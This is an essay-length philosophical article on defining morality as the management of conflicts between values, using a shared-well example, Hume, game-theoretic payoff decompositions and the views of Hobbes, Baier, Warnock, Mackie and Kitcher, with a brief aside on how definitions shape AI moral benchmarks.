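# Morality as the management of conflicts between values

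## Defining morality by its task

Some philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists define morality by its task. They start from the problem that people care about different things and get in each other's way, and they describe a morality as a body of rules for dealing with it. Most people who try to say what morality consists of instead list rules, such as not killing, not lying, keeping promises and helping those in need. On the task-based accounts, each rule is on the list because it helps deal with that problem.

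Suppose two neighbours share a well that gives a hundred buckets a day in a dry summer. One keeps sheep and needs eighty buckets, and the other grows vegetables and needs sixty. Neither is greedy or confused, but together they need forty more buckets than the well gives.

A response to this quarrel might count as moral because of the values behind it or because of what happens to the two claims. If the shepherd takes eighty buckets because she cannot bear to watch animals go thirsty, she acts from compassion, which most people consider a moral value. Suppose instead that the neighbours dislike each other but agree on fifty buckets each, so she sells part of the flock and he lets the beans die. They show little warmth, but their agreement gives some weight to both claims and ends the quarrel.

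A *value* here is something a being cares about and acts to bring about or protect. The health of the flock is one of the shepherd's values whether or not anyone else approves of it. A *norm* is a rule that members of a group follow, enforce and expect others to follow, and a *code* is a set of rules that a person or group takes as a guide to conduct. A *conflict of values* occurs when acting fully on one set of values prevents acting fully on another. *Conflict accounts* define morality by its task of managing such conflicts, while *fixed-value accounts* define it by particular values or principles, whatever task these serve.

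In the short essay *Morality is not static subsets of values*, the Mormon writer Cannon (2013) argues that equating morality with one's own values is egotism, and that equating it with the values of one's group is egotism on a larger scale. He would instead use the word "morality" for the continuing work of reconciling values with one another. He also warns that people who give up on any fixed list of values may conclude that "morality" means nothing at all.

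### Content, form and function

In *Morality, Definition of*, the philosopher Wong sorts the features people attribute to morality into material ones, which concern benefit and harm, and formal ones, such as applying universally or overriding other considerations. A third option is to define morality by its function.

One way to define morality is by its content, for example as a set of rules against harming others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* reports counterexamples from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Many people think flag-burning or cannibalism is morally wrong even when it harms nobody. They may be mistaken, but their judgments are still moral judgments. Somebody could even grow up believing that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. Content is still of some use, since everything that any society regards as a morality includes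 some concern with harm to at least some people. One can also point to familiar prohibitions on killing, stealing and cheating as examples of morality. This is enough to start a conversation, but it doesn't explain what makes those prohibitions moral ones.

A definition by form ignores what moral rules are about. The usual example is that moral requirements are the ones nobody should ever break for non-moral reasons. This is trivial if "should" means "morally should", and serious philosophers reject it if "should" means "rationally should". Bernard Gert, for instance, held that acting morally is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required. A definition by form also fails to exclude strange rules. If someone held that front doors must face east, and treated this rule as universal and overriding, it would count as a moral rule.

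Functional definitions identify morality by what its rules are for. Stephen Toulmin thought they serve the harmony of society, and the psychologist Joshua Greene holds that morality lets otherwise selfish individuals gain the benefits of cooperation. Conflict accounts are also functional definitions, so they share two unresolved problems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against such definitions in general: many things that are not moral also help people to live together, and some actual moralities do not help at all.

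### What people accept and what they would endorse

To use any of these definitions, we need to know which of two senses of "morality" it defines. In the *descriptive sense*, a morality is a code that some group or person in fact accepts. The sociologist Émile Durkheim used the word this way, taking morality to be whatever social rules a society has and enforces. In the *normative sense*, morality is the code that all rational beings would endorse under stated conditions, for example if they were impartial. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes more loosely between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is, and notes that cognitive scientists have mostly studied the judgments.

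The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares morality with food. What people regard as food includes some things they cannot digest and leaves out much that would nourish them, so it differs from what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. The things people actually regard as food may have nothing in common, even if the things they would regard as food form an orderly category. Likewise, a village whose custom gives the well to the oldest family has a morality about water in the descriptive sense, whether or not all rational beings would endorse the custom. Possibly no society has ever lived by a code that all rational beings would endorse.

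Neither sense is a full definition. Societies accept laws as well as moralities, and rational beings would presumably endorse rules of prudence, such as saving for old age, which are not moral rules. In either sense, morality's task could distinguish the moral code from the others. But it is easy to confuse the two senses. According to the encyclopedia, functional definitions of actual moralities often describe what the theorist thinks an ideal morality would do.

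A definition of morality identifies the subject that moral theories are about. Even a complete definition would not settle how the neighbours should divide a hundred buckets of water. A utilitarian would send the water wherever it does the most good, while a believer in property rights would first ask who dug the well. The definition explains why they are disagreeing about the same subject. Adding detail about who has to endorse the code, and under what conditions, gradually turns the definition into a theory.

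### The thesis, weak and strong

A conflict account in its full-strength form comes to roughly this:

> A code is a morality for certain parties only if its task is to manage conflicts between their values through rules that give some weight to each party's values.

The last clause rules out settling conflicts by force alone. If the shepherd's large brother stands by the well with a club, the conflict will soon be over, but hardly anyone would call the result a morality. The thesis doesn't specify how much weight each party's values must get, which is a question for moral theory.

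"Manage" is also deliberately weaker than "settle", because no code would count as a morality if it had to settle every conflict. The encyclopedia, drawing on Gert, compares morality to pickup basketball, which has rules but no referee. Players agree about most fouls and argue about the rest, and no one has the authority to end the argument. When people need a ruling on a moral dispute, they go to law or politics.

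The thesis states only a necessary condition. Courts also manage conflicts, using written rules, penalties and officials, so a complete definition would have to distinguish morality from them.

A *weak* version holds that managing conflict is one of the things morality does. This is hard to deny, but it does not define morality, just as "hammers can hold down paper" does not define a hammer. The *strong* version, stated above, holds that nothing counts as morality unless it manages conflict. It faces at least three sorts of apparent counterexample.

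- **Duties to oneself.** Kant may have thought that people who neglect their talents do wrong even if no one else is affected. Hobbes and Mill confined morality to conduct that affects others, which suits the strong thesis better. The encyclopedia leans towards their side on the substance but declines to make it part of the definition, because the point is controversial.
- **Rules about harmless acts.** Barrett mentions eating disapproved food and privately thinking bad thoughts about someone. Here a defender can answer that the thesis is about whole codes. A food taboo may be a moral rule because it belongs to a code that, taken together, manages conflicts. The price is that the thesis then explains very little about any single rule.
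- **Moralities that make things worse.** Imagine an honour code that demands revenge for every insult and keeps two families at war for a century. The encyclopedia suggests a possible way out: a diseased heart fails to pump and is still a heart, because pumping is what hearts are for.

I​t is the third that seems to me​ most serious.

In biology, saying that hearts are for pumping means that they exist because pumping kept ancestors alive. A defender of the strong thesis needs a similar explanation of what codes are for, perhaps based on why groups adopted them or why they lasted. Without that explanation, the "task" of the honour code is only what an outsider would like it to do.

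### Whose conflicts?

The dispute over the well is the plainest case, a conflict between people. But suppose the shepherd once promised the gardener's father that his garden would never go dry. She now also has a conflict within herself, between caring for her flock and keeping her promise, and she would have it even if the gardener never complained.

Counting inner conflicts helps the strong thesis by letting it again include Kant's duties to oneself, since developing a talent and enjoying a comfortable evening are values that can conflict within one person. But someone torn between a holiday and a pension also has an inner conflict, and a definition of morality has to exclude prudential questions of this sort. A conflict account that covers inner conflicts therefore needs some other way to distinguish morality from prudence.

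Whole moral codes can also conflict. Barrett gives the example of religious dress, which some people consider a moral duty and others consider harmful to society. Each side already has a morality in the descriptive sense and uses it to condemn the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether to describe a clash between a religious group's code and its society's code as a conflict between two moralities, within one morality, or between the group's code and morality itself.

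A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *A confusion about deontology and consequentialism* proposed distinguishing moral claims from ethics. People make moral claims all the time, on the authority of religion, tradition or their own conscience. According to the commenter, ethics begins when these claims are incompatible and people have to debate in public what should happen next, and law and politics come in as societies grow more complex. Another participant doubted that moral claims ever came before debate. People seldom bother to make moral claims that everyone already accepts and obeys, so a moral claim is normally part of an argument from the start. That seems right about most moral talk, but the proposal can survive the objection, because two people can argue from the start and still lack a rule they both accept for ending the argument.

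### Can one person's values be a morality?

A blunter exchange about the strong thesis also took place on LessWrong, in *Who gets to set the axioms and rules for ethicality?* One participant asked why anyone should call a system "ethics" if it cannot do what ethics is supposed to do. When asked what that was, the participant answered, "Reconcile one's preferences with those of others."

The argument for this answer starts from a conflict between two people. Suppose A thinks it right to kill B, B thinks it wrong, and both have reflected carefully and are not mistaken about what they value. Someone who takes a morality to be a person's private system of values can say without contradiction that the killing is right by A's values and wrong by B's, much as A may be tall and B short. But this does not help settle the conflict, because it gives A no reason to hold back and a bystander no way to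 judge between them. Similarly, a traffic code that let each driver choose a side of the road would be consistent for each driver but would not prevent collisions. So A has values, and perhaps a conscience, but on the strong thesis he does not yet have a morality.

Most people care about what other people care about, so A's private values often restrain him already. But if A lacks that concern, his remaining values still count as his morality under the private-values view, and counting them as morality doesn't make B any safer.

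The critic replied in the thread that the dispute is about a word. Reconciling preferences is one goal a person might assign to ethics, the critic said, but the dictionary definition, moral principles that govern a person's or group's behaviour, does not entail it. Another comment compared such disputes to the word "tier", which means one thing in English and another in German. If one side uses "morality" for A's values and the other uses it for rules between A and B, both can exist and the two sides have nothing left to disagree about.

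Ordinary usage gives this reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do speak of a particular person's morality, and the main restriction is that the person must be willing for others to follow the same code. The psychologist Audun Dahl, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, thinks that empirical researchers have no pressing need for the one correct definition, as long as they make clear which one they are using. So the case of A and B leaves open whether "morality" can mean private values, but it does establish that private values can leave a task undone, whatever that task is called.

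The reply about words does not answer another question in the thread, which is why two different codes should both be called "ethics". They must have something in common, presumably more than the word itself. It could be a shared task, but it could also be a shared form, so the question does not settle the matter in favor of the conflict account. Critics of that account do, however, need to name an alternative to a shared task.

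### Why the word matters

Arguments about morality often take a definition for granted. According to Wong, arguments about the content and authority of morality rely on varying definitions, which undermines them. For example, two people may argue about whether everyone has reason to be moral when one of them already defines morality as something everyone has reason to follow.

The choice of definition also affects how AI systems are built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that developers are likely to use a definition of morality both to gather training data and to set benchmarks for whether a system is acceptable. It finds no small, widely shared set of such benchmarks, which is unsurprising because there is no widely shared definition. In a 2023 survey it cites, Karina Vida, Judith Simon and Anne Lauscher reviewed nearly a hundred papers on morality in AI and language processing,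 and found it unclear whether the research treated morality purely empirically or also normatively. A model that has learned to predict what people condemn has learned something about morality in the descriptive sense, but its developers may still describe it as knowing right from wrong.

In the well example, two tests of an AI system's advice to the shepherd could give very different results. A developer with a fixed-value account might score the advice for compassion and honesty. A developer with a conflict account would check whether it addressed the gardener's interests at all and whether he could live with it. Advice to take eighty buckets for the sake of the sheep, and to be frank with the gardener about it, might do well on the first test but would probably fail the second.

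## Identical, compatible and opposed values

The neighbours at the well quarrel only because the summer is dry. If it rains and the well gives a hundred and fifty buckets a day, enough for both, the quarrel ends, although the shepherd still cares as much about her flock and the gardener about his beans. So a conflict of values depends on resources as well as values. It also depends on the parties' other options. If the shepherd can drive her sheep to a stream, the gardener can have his sixty buckets even in a drought.

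Whether people come into conflict also depends on their beliefs. Suppose the well gives a hundred and fifty buckets, but both neighbours think it gives a hundred. They may fight even though there is enough water for both. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, use a formal model of conflict that represents each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions alongside the true state of affairs. The model separates actual conflicts from those the parties only believe in, where a solution that suits everyone exists but they fail to see it. Measuring the water would resolve the neighbours' conflict. Neighbours can also overestimate the well, in which case they will see no conflict until the water runs short.

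The same two sets of values can therefore conflict one year and not the next. Sorting them by how they are related is still useful, because the relationship affects what a rule could do for the people who hold them.

### Identical values

Suppose two sisters want their mother to recover from an illness, and neither cares which of them brings it about. If she recovers, both get everything they wanted, so their interests do not clash and neither has reason to ask the other for a concession.

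People with identical values can still get in each other's way. Drivers who want only that everybody gets home unhurt still have to pick a side of the road, and either side will do as long as they all pick the same one. Rogers, in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*, points out that neither side is the morally correct one, even in a world without sin. The drivers need a *convention*, a norm that could have been otherwise and that people follow mainly because others do.

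The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Political Society* (1751), remarked that people cannot even pass each other on the road without rules. In his day, light carriages gave way to heavy ones and empty carriages to loaded ones, for convenience. Travellers heading for the capital also had precedence over those leaving it, though the opposite rule would have prevented just as many collisions. The best explanation Hume could find was some idea of the dignity of the great city.

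Disagreement about facts causes more trouble. If one sister thinks surgery will save their mother and the other thinks it will kill her, each may obstruct the other while meaning well. Enough evidence about the surgery would end their dispute, but no amount of evidence would end the one between the shepherd and the gardener in a real drought.

Enemies can also "want the same thing". In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant repeats a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France, that whatever his brother Charles wanted, he wanted too. Charles, the Emperor Charles V, wanted Milan. Each ruler held the value "that I should have Milan", which is *agent-relative*, meaning that it refers to its holder. If we replace "I" with each ruler's name, we get two different values, and only one of them can be satisfied. If both had simply wanted Milan to be well governed, no matter by whom, that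 shared value would not have set them against each other.

Kant disagreed with writers who wanted to make the desire for happiness a universal moral law because everyone has it. He argued that people who desire happiness do not all desire the same thing, since each desires his own welfare. One person's welfare is compatible with the welfare of others only by accident.

Agent-relative values need not be selfish. Two fathers may each want their own daughter to win the only scholarship, without wanting anything for themselves. Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), thought most people care more about others, taken together, than about themselves. But he thought they care most about their own relations and friends, and he considered this generosity almost as bad for a large society as narrow selfishness. So giving everyone the same values would not bring peace if those values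 were agent-relative. Exact copies of a man who wants to be king, for example, would compete for the throne.

### Compatible values

Values are compatible when people want different things and can all have them. Sometimes the values are unrelated, as when one villager collects beetles and another plays chess. But people with different values can also help each other. A shepherd with spare manure and no vegetables can trade with a gardener who has vegetables and poor soil, and each gets something more useful to them than what they gave up. Two shepherds with spare manure would have nothing to sell each other, so a difference in values is often what makes a deal possible.

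Scarcity can turn compatible values into conflicting ones, as it did at the well. Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), observed that people tend to treat scarce things as property. Nobody claims to own the air, but in countries where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people may own the water and leave the land in common.

In his earlier work, Hume divided the goods people enjoy into the satisfactions of the mind, the advantages of the body, and possessions. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of the mind. Someone can deprive me of a bodily advantage, for instance by breaking my leg, but gets no use out of it. A thief can use possessions as well as their owner could, and there are never enough of them to go round. Hume concluded that clashing passions would do little harm if it were not for possessions.

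That seems too optimistic. Some people's values concern how other people live, and abundance does nothing to reconcile such values. The dispute over religious dress that Barrett describes would continue even if everyone had all the clothing they wanted. Hume's view is surprising given that he wrote about a century after Europe's wars of religion. He thought that once a society had settled its rules of property, it would have little left to do to achieve perfect harmony, because envy and revenge are occasional while greed is constant.

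### Opposed values, and the cases in between

Two people's values are opposed when whatever is better for one is worse for the other. The clearest case is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. An example is two heirs who care only about money and are dividing a fixed sum. No division is better for both of them than another, so neither has anything to offer the other.

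Conflicts in which neither side could gain from an agreement are rarer than they seem. Charles V and Francis I both wanted Milan, and only one of them could have it. But both lost men and money fighting over it, and Charles's army captured Francis at Pavia in 1525. Both could have gained from an agreement to fight less destructively. Hume noted that people cannot even kill each other without rules, since war has its laws, and that gangs of robbers need rules of fair dealing among themselves.

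Two sides are in a *mixed-motive game* when both would gain by agreeing but they disagree over which agreement to reach. In the related prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a formula that separates the two motives. If an outcome gives the first party a payoff of *a* and the second a payoff of *b*, then

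> (a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

The first pair on the right is the *shared part*, which is the same for both parties. The second is the *rival part*, in which one party's gain is the other's loss. Adding the two pairs gives *a* and *b*.

Suppose two friends are choosing between a concert and a film. She prefers the concert and he prefers the film, but neither enjoys going alone. The concert gives them payoffs of (2, 1), the film gives (1, 2), and going separately gives (0, 0). The shared part of the concert's payoffs is their average, (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and the rival part is each person's difference from that average, +0.5 for her and −0.5 for him. For the film, the shared part is also 1.5, but the rival parts are reversed. If they go separately, the shared and rival parts are both zero. An evening together is therefore worth 1.5 to each of them, plus or minus half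 a point depending on where they go.

Whether the parties' values conflict depends on how the shared and rival parts change between outcomes. If the shared part never changes, the parties are dividing a fixed total and their values are opposed. If the rival part never changes, they rank the outcomes in the same order and have nothing to dispute, even if one of them is much better off in every outcome.

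Kalai and Kalai give the example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they set up in the same place, they split the customers equally.

| First vendor | Second vendor | Payoffs ($) | Shared part, each ($) | Rival part ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | +40, −40 |
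| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | +20, −20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | +260, −260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | +100, −100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $400 between them. If the second vendor moved to the airport, they would make $680 between them. That outcome has both the largest shared part and the largest rival part in the table. But the second vendor's earnings would fall from $100 to $80, so he has no reason to move unless the first vendor pays him. Kalai and Kalai use the decomposition to calculate the payment. They start with the largest shared part, $340 for each vendor. Then they treat the rival parts as a separate game, in which both vendors would choose the beach, giving the first +$100 and the second −$100. Adding the two results gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240,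 so she should pay him $160 of her $600. Each then earns $140 more than if both had gone to the beach.

The formula adds one person's payoff to another's, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Kalai and Kalai measure payoffs in money and assume that the parties can pay each other and make binding agreements. Their fuller treatment, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), covers only two-person games of this sort.

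The two friends have no common unit for enjoyment. Multiplying all his payoffs by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but the concert's payoffs become (2, 10). Its shared part rises to 6, and its rival part changes from half a point against him to four points in his favour. So for most moral conflicts, the formula illustrates how common and rival interests can mix but does not measure them.

The rival part can also change when there is no conflict. Suppose staying at home gives the friends (0, 0) and a day at the seaside gives (10, 1). Both want to go, but the rival part of going is +4.5 for her and −4.5 for him, because she would enjoy it more. They have something to argue about only if he can refuse to go unless she does him a favour in return.

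### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume's best-known contribution here is his account of the conditions under which rules of justice are of any use, which philosophers now call the *circumstances of justice*. By justice he meant mainly respect for property and the keeping of promises.

In *Of Justice*, Hume changes one condition at a time. First he imagines that nature supplies everybody with everything they could want, so nobody has to farm or make clothes. Nobody would then think of dividing goods into mine and yours, because if you took my apple, I could just take another.

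Next, Hume puts scarcity back and supposes instead that everyone cares about every other person as much as about themselves. I would not need your promise of help, because you would already want to help me, unless helping would hurt you more than it benefited me, in which case I would be the first to stop you. Hume thought close families come near this condition and largely ignore property among themselves.

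At the opposite extreme, such as after a shipwreck or in a starving city under siege, he thinks self-preservation overrides the ordinary rules of property. Likewise, a decent man who falls among violent criminals, far from any law, may arm himself with any sword he can reach, whoever owns it.

Ordinary life lies between these extremes. People are partial to themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing, and goods are scarce but work can increase the supply. In these conditions everyone gains from a rule that secures people's possessions. In the earlier work, Hume explains that such a rule need not begin with a promise. Two men in a boat row in time because each sees that he benefits from doing so as long as the other does. A rule of property can develop in the same way, as people repeatedly find out how inconvenient it is to break it.

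Hume concludes that making justice useless also removes the obligation to be just. The case of abundance supports this fairly well for rules about property, but not for all rules. Hume himself says that other people can injure our bodies even though they gain nothing by it. A jealous man in paradise could still break his rival's arm, so a rule against assault would be useful there. Abundance also wouldn't provide enough of the things that only one person can have, such as first place in a race.

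The case of extreme want is less convincing. It may be impossible to rely on a rule in a lifeboat, but many people would still say that a strong man does wrong if he takes the last water from a child.

Hume says that every social virtue other than justice would flourish in a world of plenty, so he does not claim that morality as a whole would disappear there. To conclude that people in such a world have no morality, we would need to add the strong thesis that a code is a morality only if its task is to manage conflicts. It sounds odd to say that kind and loyal people have no morality. A defender of the thesis can reply that it is about codes, and that people can be kind without having a code.

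### Would beings with identical values need a morality?

The strong thesis seems to imply that beings who all want the same state of the world need no morality, since their values don't conflict. One objection is that they would still need rules to coordinate their actions.

Legal philosophers have long argued about whether a society of angels who never want to do wrong would need law. The legal scholar Anna Lukina finds that Joseph Raz and Thomas Aquinas, writing centuries apart and from opposed traditions, both held that morally perfect beings would still need law to coordinate their actions. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians mentions Gregory Kavka's related argument that even angels would need a state, because people without moral flaws can still have legitimate conflicts of interest. The post supports Kavka's critic Christopher Freiman and calls it puzzling that people who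 never act wrongly should need a state.

Kavka's angels have different interests, so the view that morality manages conflicts between values applies easily to them. It is harder to apply to angels who only need to coordinate, because they need a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and that rule does not settle any conflict between their values.

But their rule probably wouldn't be a moral one. An angel who drove on the wrong side would have made a mistake, like someone who misreads a map. She would not have been tempted to gain at anyone's expense, so blaming or punishing her would do no good, and a clearer road sign would be enough. Human traffic rules are different because some drivers would put others at risk to save five minutes. If this reply is right, a choice between equally good conventions is not a counterexample to the strong thesis.

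Disagreement about facts is a more serious problem for the thesis. Suppose the sister who fears the surgery hides the consent form. She is acting on a value that both sisters share, but if she is wrong, their mother dies. Beings with identical values but different beliefs would have a use for rules against deception and rules about who decides. These look like moral rules, and the deceived sister would have a real complaint, even though the sisters' values do not conflict. A defender could amend the thesis to say that morality manages conflicts between what people are trying to do, whether the conflicts come from their values or their beliefs. The amendment is modest, but a defender who makes it concedes that beings with identical values can still need morality.

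Another objection comes from the LessWrong post *Morality as "Coordination", vs "Do-Gooding"*, which separates the morality that lets people work together from the morality of doing what one thinks right. A commenter there describes do-gooding as seeing some worlds as better than others and steering towards the better ones. Beings with identical values could still do this. If they all devoted their lives to curing sick animals, most people would call their work moral, even though it settled no conflict among them. The defender can again answer that the thesis is about codes, but then much of what people admire falls outside morality.

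### One being alone

Hume also imagined human beings who never met and could each survive and reproduce without help. He thought such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Kant's duties to oneself are the obvious counterexample, since a castaway could violate them by neglecting his talents or degrading himself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* distinguishes duties *owed to* oneself from duties merely *regarding* oneself. If you promise a friend to stop wearing tacky hats, the duty is about you, but you owe it to your friend. Many supposed duties to oneself are like this, such as a parent's duty to stay healthy for the children. A castaway with no hope of rescue has no friend or children to owe anything to, so he must owe his duties to himself or to nobody.

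In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can owe a duty to himself. If I owe you five dollars, you have a right to the money, and you can release me by giving up that right. If I owed myself five dollars, I could release myself whenever I liked. But a duty that I can cancel at will does not bind me. Singer concluded that when people say they have a duty to themselves to do something, they are speaking figuratively and mean that it would be foolish not to do it. If he is right, the castaway is not a counterexample to the strong thesis.

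Others think that duties to oneself can bind. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that people can release themselves from a duty without contradiction. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, argues that a duty may still give someone a reason to comply even if their present self can waive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, a decision may fail to waive a duty when the two come from different perspectives within a person. For example, someone may decide as a philosopher to skip the gym and finish a paper, but as an athlete she could still demand the exercise.

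Paul Schofield considers the perspectives a person occupies at different times. He argues that a young smoker's future self could legitimately demand that he stop, and that the smoker cannot waive this demand because he does not yet occupy that future perspective. Critics object that this is too strict because it seems to forbid taking a medicine that cures a severe illness now but has moderate side effects later.

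Schaab's and Schofield's views suit a conflict account fairly well, because they find something like two parties within one person. Schofield borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, arranges things so that his older self cannot fund conservative causes. The two selves clearly have opposed values. But the approach would also let a pensioner complain that her younger self saved too little, which is a matter of prudence rather than morality.

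Rakow and colleagues model a machine's moral and social obligations as an extra agent whose goals may conflict with the machine's own, though this agent cannot hinder the machine. This is a sensible approach to design. But defending the strong thesis by adding such an agent wherever a duty seems to need a second party would be circular, because the agent gets its goals from the obligations that the thesis is supposed to explain.

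The hardest case is therefore a castaway who degrades himself, never regrets it and never wants to live differently. Many Kantians would say that he violates a duty of self-respect that he cannot waive. But the case contains no conflict of values for this duty to manage. A defender of the strong thesis has to deny that the duty is moral, and anyone who is sure that it is moral has a reason to reject the thesis.

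## Philosophers who define morality as a remedy for conflict

Philosophers who think morality has a task disagree about which problem it is meant to remedy, so they also disagree about the remedy and how to tell whether it has worked. An example from game theory helps compare their views.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the neighbours at the well have agreed to take fifty buckets a day each. Each can keep the agreement or secretly take more at night. In the table, the shepherd's payoff comes first and the gardener's second, and a higher number means a better outcome by that person's own standards.

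| | Gardener keeps the agreement | Gardener cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Shepherd keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Shepherd cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the gardener keeps the agreement, the shepherd gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by cheating. If he cheats, she gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by cheating. She does better by cheating whatever he does, and he is in the same position. So both cheat and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping the agreement. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and a promise alone would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

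Now suppose a cheat loses 3 points, whether through a fine, the anger of the village or a bad conscience. Cheating an honest neighbour then brings 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement, and cheating a dishonest one brings 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from keeping it. Both neighbours therefore keep the agreement, as they would with any penalty above 2 points. Each has a selfish reason to want a rule with such a penalty, even though it binds them too.

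### Hobbes and Baier

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651 after years of civil war, thought the problem was insecurity. Without a common power over them, everyone has reason to fear a violent death, and cooperation is nearly impossible. His remedy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, is obedience to a sovereign, a person or group that decides every social and political question and answers to nobody. The remedy works if people can live in peace. Hobbes thought there were moral rules, such as keeping one's agreements, but that people could not safely follow them until a sovereign enforced them with penalties.

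Hobbes's argument needs only modest assumptions about people, chiefly that they have a strong interest in staying alive. Eggers, in *Religious conflict and moral consensus*, explains that modern followers such as David Gauthier hope to use the same strategy to get past religious disagreement. But believers who would rather die than live alongside heretics do not accept its starting point. Hobbes's remedy is also hard to reconcile with the strong thesis, which requires rules that give some weight to each party's values. A sovereign who ended all fighting by terror would bring peace, but his orders might serve none of his subjects' values except their wish to stay alive.

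Kurt Baier, in *The Moral Point of View* (1958), saw self-interest itself as the problem, because people who always follow it may all end up worse off than they could have been. His remedy is a set of rules that override self-interest whenever it would benefit everyone alike if everyone set it aside. The rules succeed if everyone is better off under them than if each person had pursued their own interest. On this account, a moral person follows the rules even when nobody is watching.

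Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, reports that Baier also required a group's moral rules to be part of its customs, to be backed by moral pressure, to be more than taboos and to be suitable for teaching to everyone. The last requirement excludes the rule "cheat when others are honest", because anyone hoping to profit from that rule would be foolish to teach it.

According to teaching notes from SIUE, a university in Illinois, Baier explains why a selfish person should accept moral rules by presenting a choice between a world governed by self-interest and one governed by morality. The selfish world would sink into Hobbes's war of all against all, so everyone has a selfish reason to prefer the moral one. The notes object that this is only a reason to want to live among moral people. A clever scoundrel in a world of honest people would do best, with a payoff of 5 while they got 0.

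Bloomfield is wary of saying that the scoundrel simply has no morality. The scoundrel does live by a rule, however despicable, and anyone who defines morality so that this rule doesn't count as a moral outlook has already taken a side on a moral question. Bloomfield's warning also applies to the strong thesis, which excludes the scoundrel's rule because the rule gives no weight to anyone else's values.

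### Warnock and Mackie on limited sympathies

In his 1971 book *The Object of Morality*, the Oxford philosopher G. J. Warnock started from what he called the human predicament. He thought things tend to go badly for people, partly because resources are limited but mainly because people have limited sympathy for others.

We can use the table to estimate roughly how much sympathy the neighbours would need. Suppose the payoffs are in a common unit and each neighbour cares half as much about the other's payoff as about their own. If the gardener is honest, the shepherd's total is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 for keeping the agreement and 5 + 0 = 5 for cheating, so she still cheats. To prefer honesty, she would have to give his payoff more than two-thirds of the weight she gives her own, which is a lot to ask of neighbours who dislike each other.

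Warnock's remedy is a set of good dispositions that counteract the limits of sympathy. Don Locke's article *The Object of Morality, and the Obligation to Keep a Promise* lists the four main ones: not harming others, fairness, helping others and not deceiving them. Each gives rise to a moral principle. The dispositions succeed to the extent that they improve the human predicament.

Moonan notes in a review of *The Object of Morality* that Warnock did not count industriousness, courage or self-control as moral virtues, because they make improvement possible without tending to bring it about. A burglar, for example, can use all three. Warnock also held that no principle could be reduced to another, so some predicaments have no solution. A code designed to relieve conflicts can therefore create new ones, such as when preventing an injury requires a lie.

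Moonan objected to the general idea that morality serves to improve the human predicament. He remarked that cookery books also contribute to that improvement, and that if the aim is to enlarge people's sympathies, behavioural conditioning might do it better than morality. The point about cookery books is less damaging to a definition that names a particular problem, such as conflict over water, than to one that mentions only improvement, because few cookery books help with such conflicts. But conditioning might well make neighbours less quarrelsome, so a definition based on conflict has to specify that morality works through rules.

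In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie saw the same problem as Warnock but thought the remedy was an institution. Ridge (2020) explains in *Reinventing Ethics* that Mackie meant a social practice, such as chess, whose participants follow certain patterns of behaviour and penalise those who don't. Unlike the rules of chess, moral rules are meant to counteract limited sympathy.

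Mackie is best known for denying that objective values exist as "part of the fabric of the universe". He thought people make morality rather than discover it, and sometimes need to remake it. According to an abstract of his book, he saw morality as a device that stays basically the same but changes significantly with the human condition. It succeeds if it still serves its purpose. For example, Mackie thought the duty to keep promises was worth preserving, but suspected that patriotism had outlived its usefulness.

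He also distinguished two senses of "morality". In the broad sense it is a complete theory of how to act, and in the narrow sense it is the part that counteracts limited sympathy. If the castaway who degrades himself has a duty of self-respect, that duty belongs to morality in the broad sense, so it is not a counterexample to the strong thesis, which concerns only the narrow sense. But the thesis is then much weaker than it seemed, because it defines only one of the things people call morality.

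### Kitcher on failures of altruism

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, defines a *psychological altruist* as an animal that adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in others, without expecting a reward. He argues that our ancestors, like chimpanzees and bonobos, had enough altruism to live together but not enough to do so smoothly, so they had to spend a lot of time making peace. He attributes this tension to *altruism failure*, which happens when someone does not adjust to another's evident wishes.

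Kitcher suggests that the remedy began with the ability to give oneself orders such as "Don't do that!" Small bands then worked out rules together, probably starting with orders to share and bans on violence. He calls the result a social technology and compares it with transport. Cars let people travel faster but also created a need for roads, signals and driving lessons. Similarly, rules for sharing encouraged people to divide up their work, which gave them new talents to develop and new ambitions. Ethics then acquired another function, enlarging the possibilities of human life.

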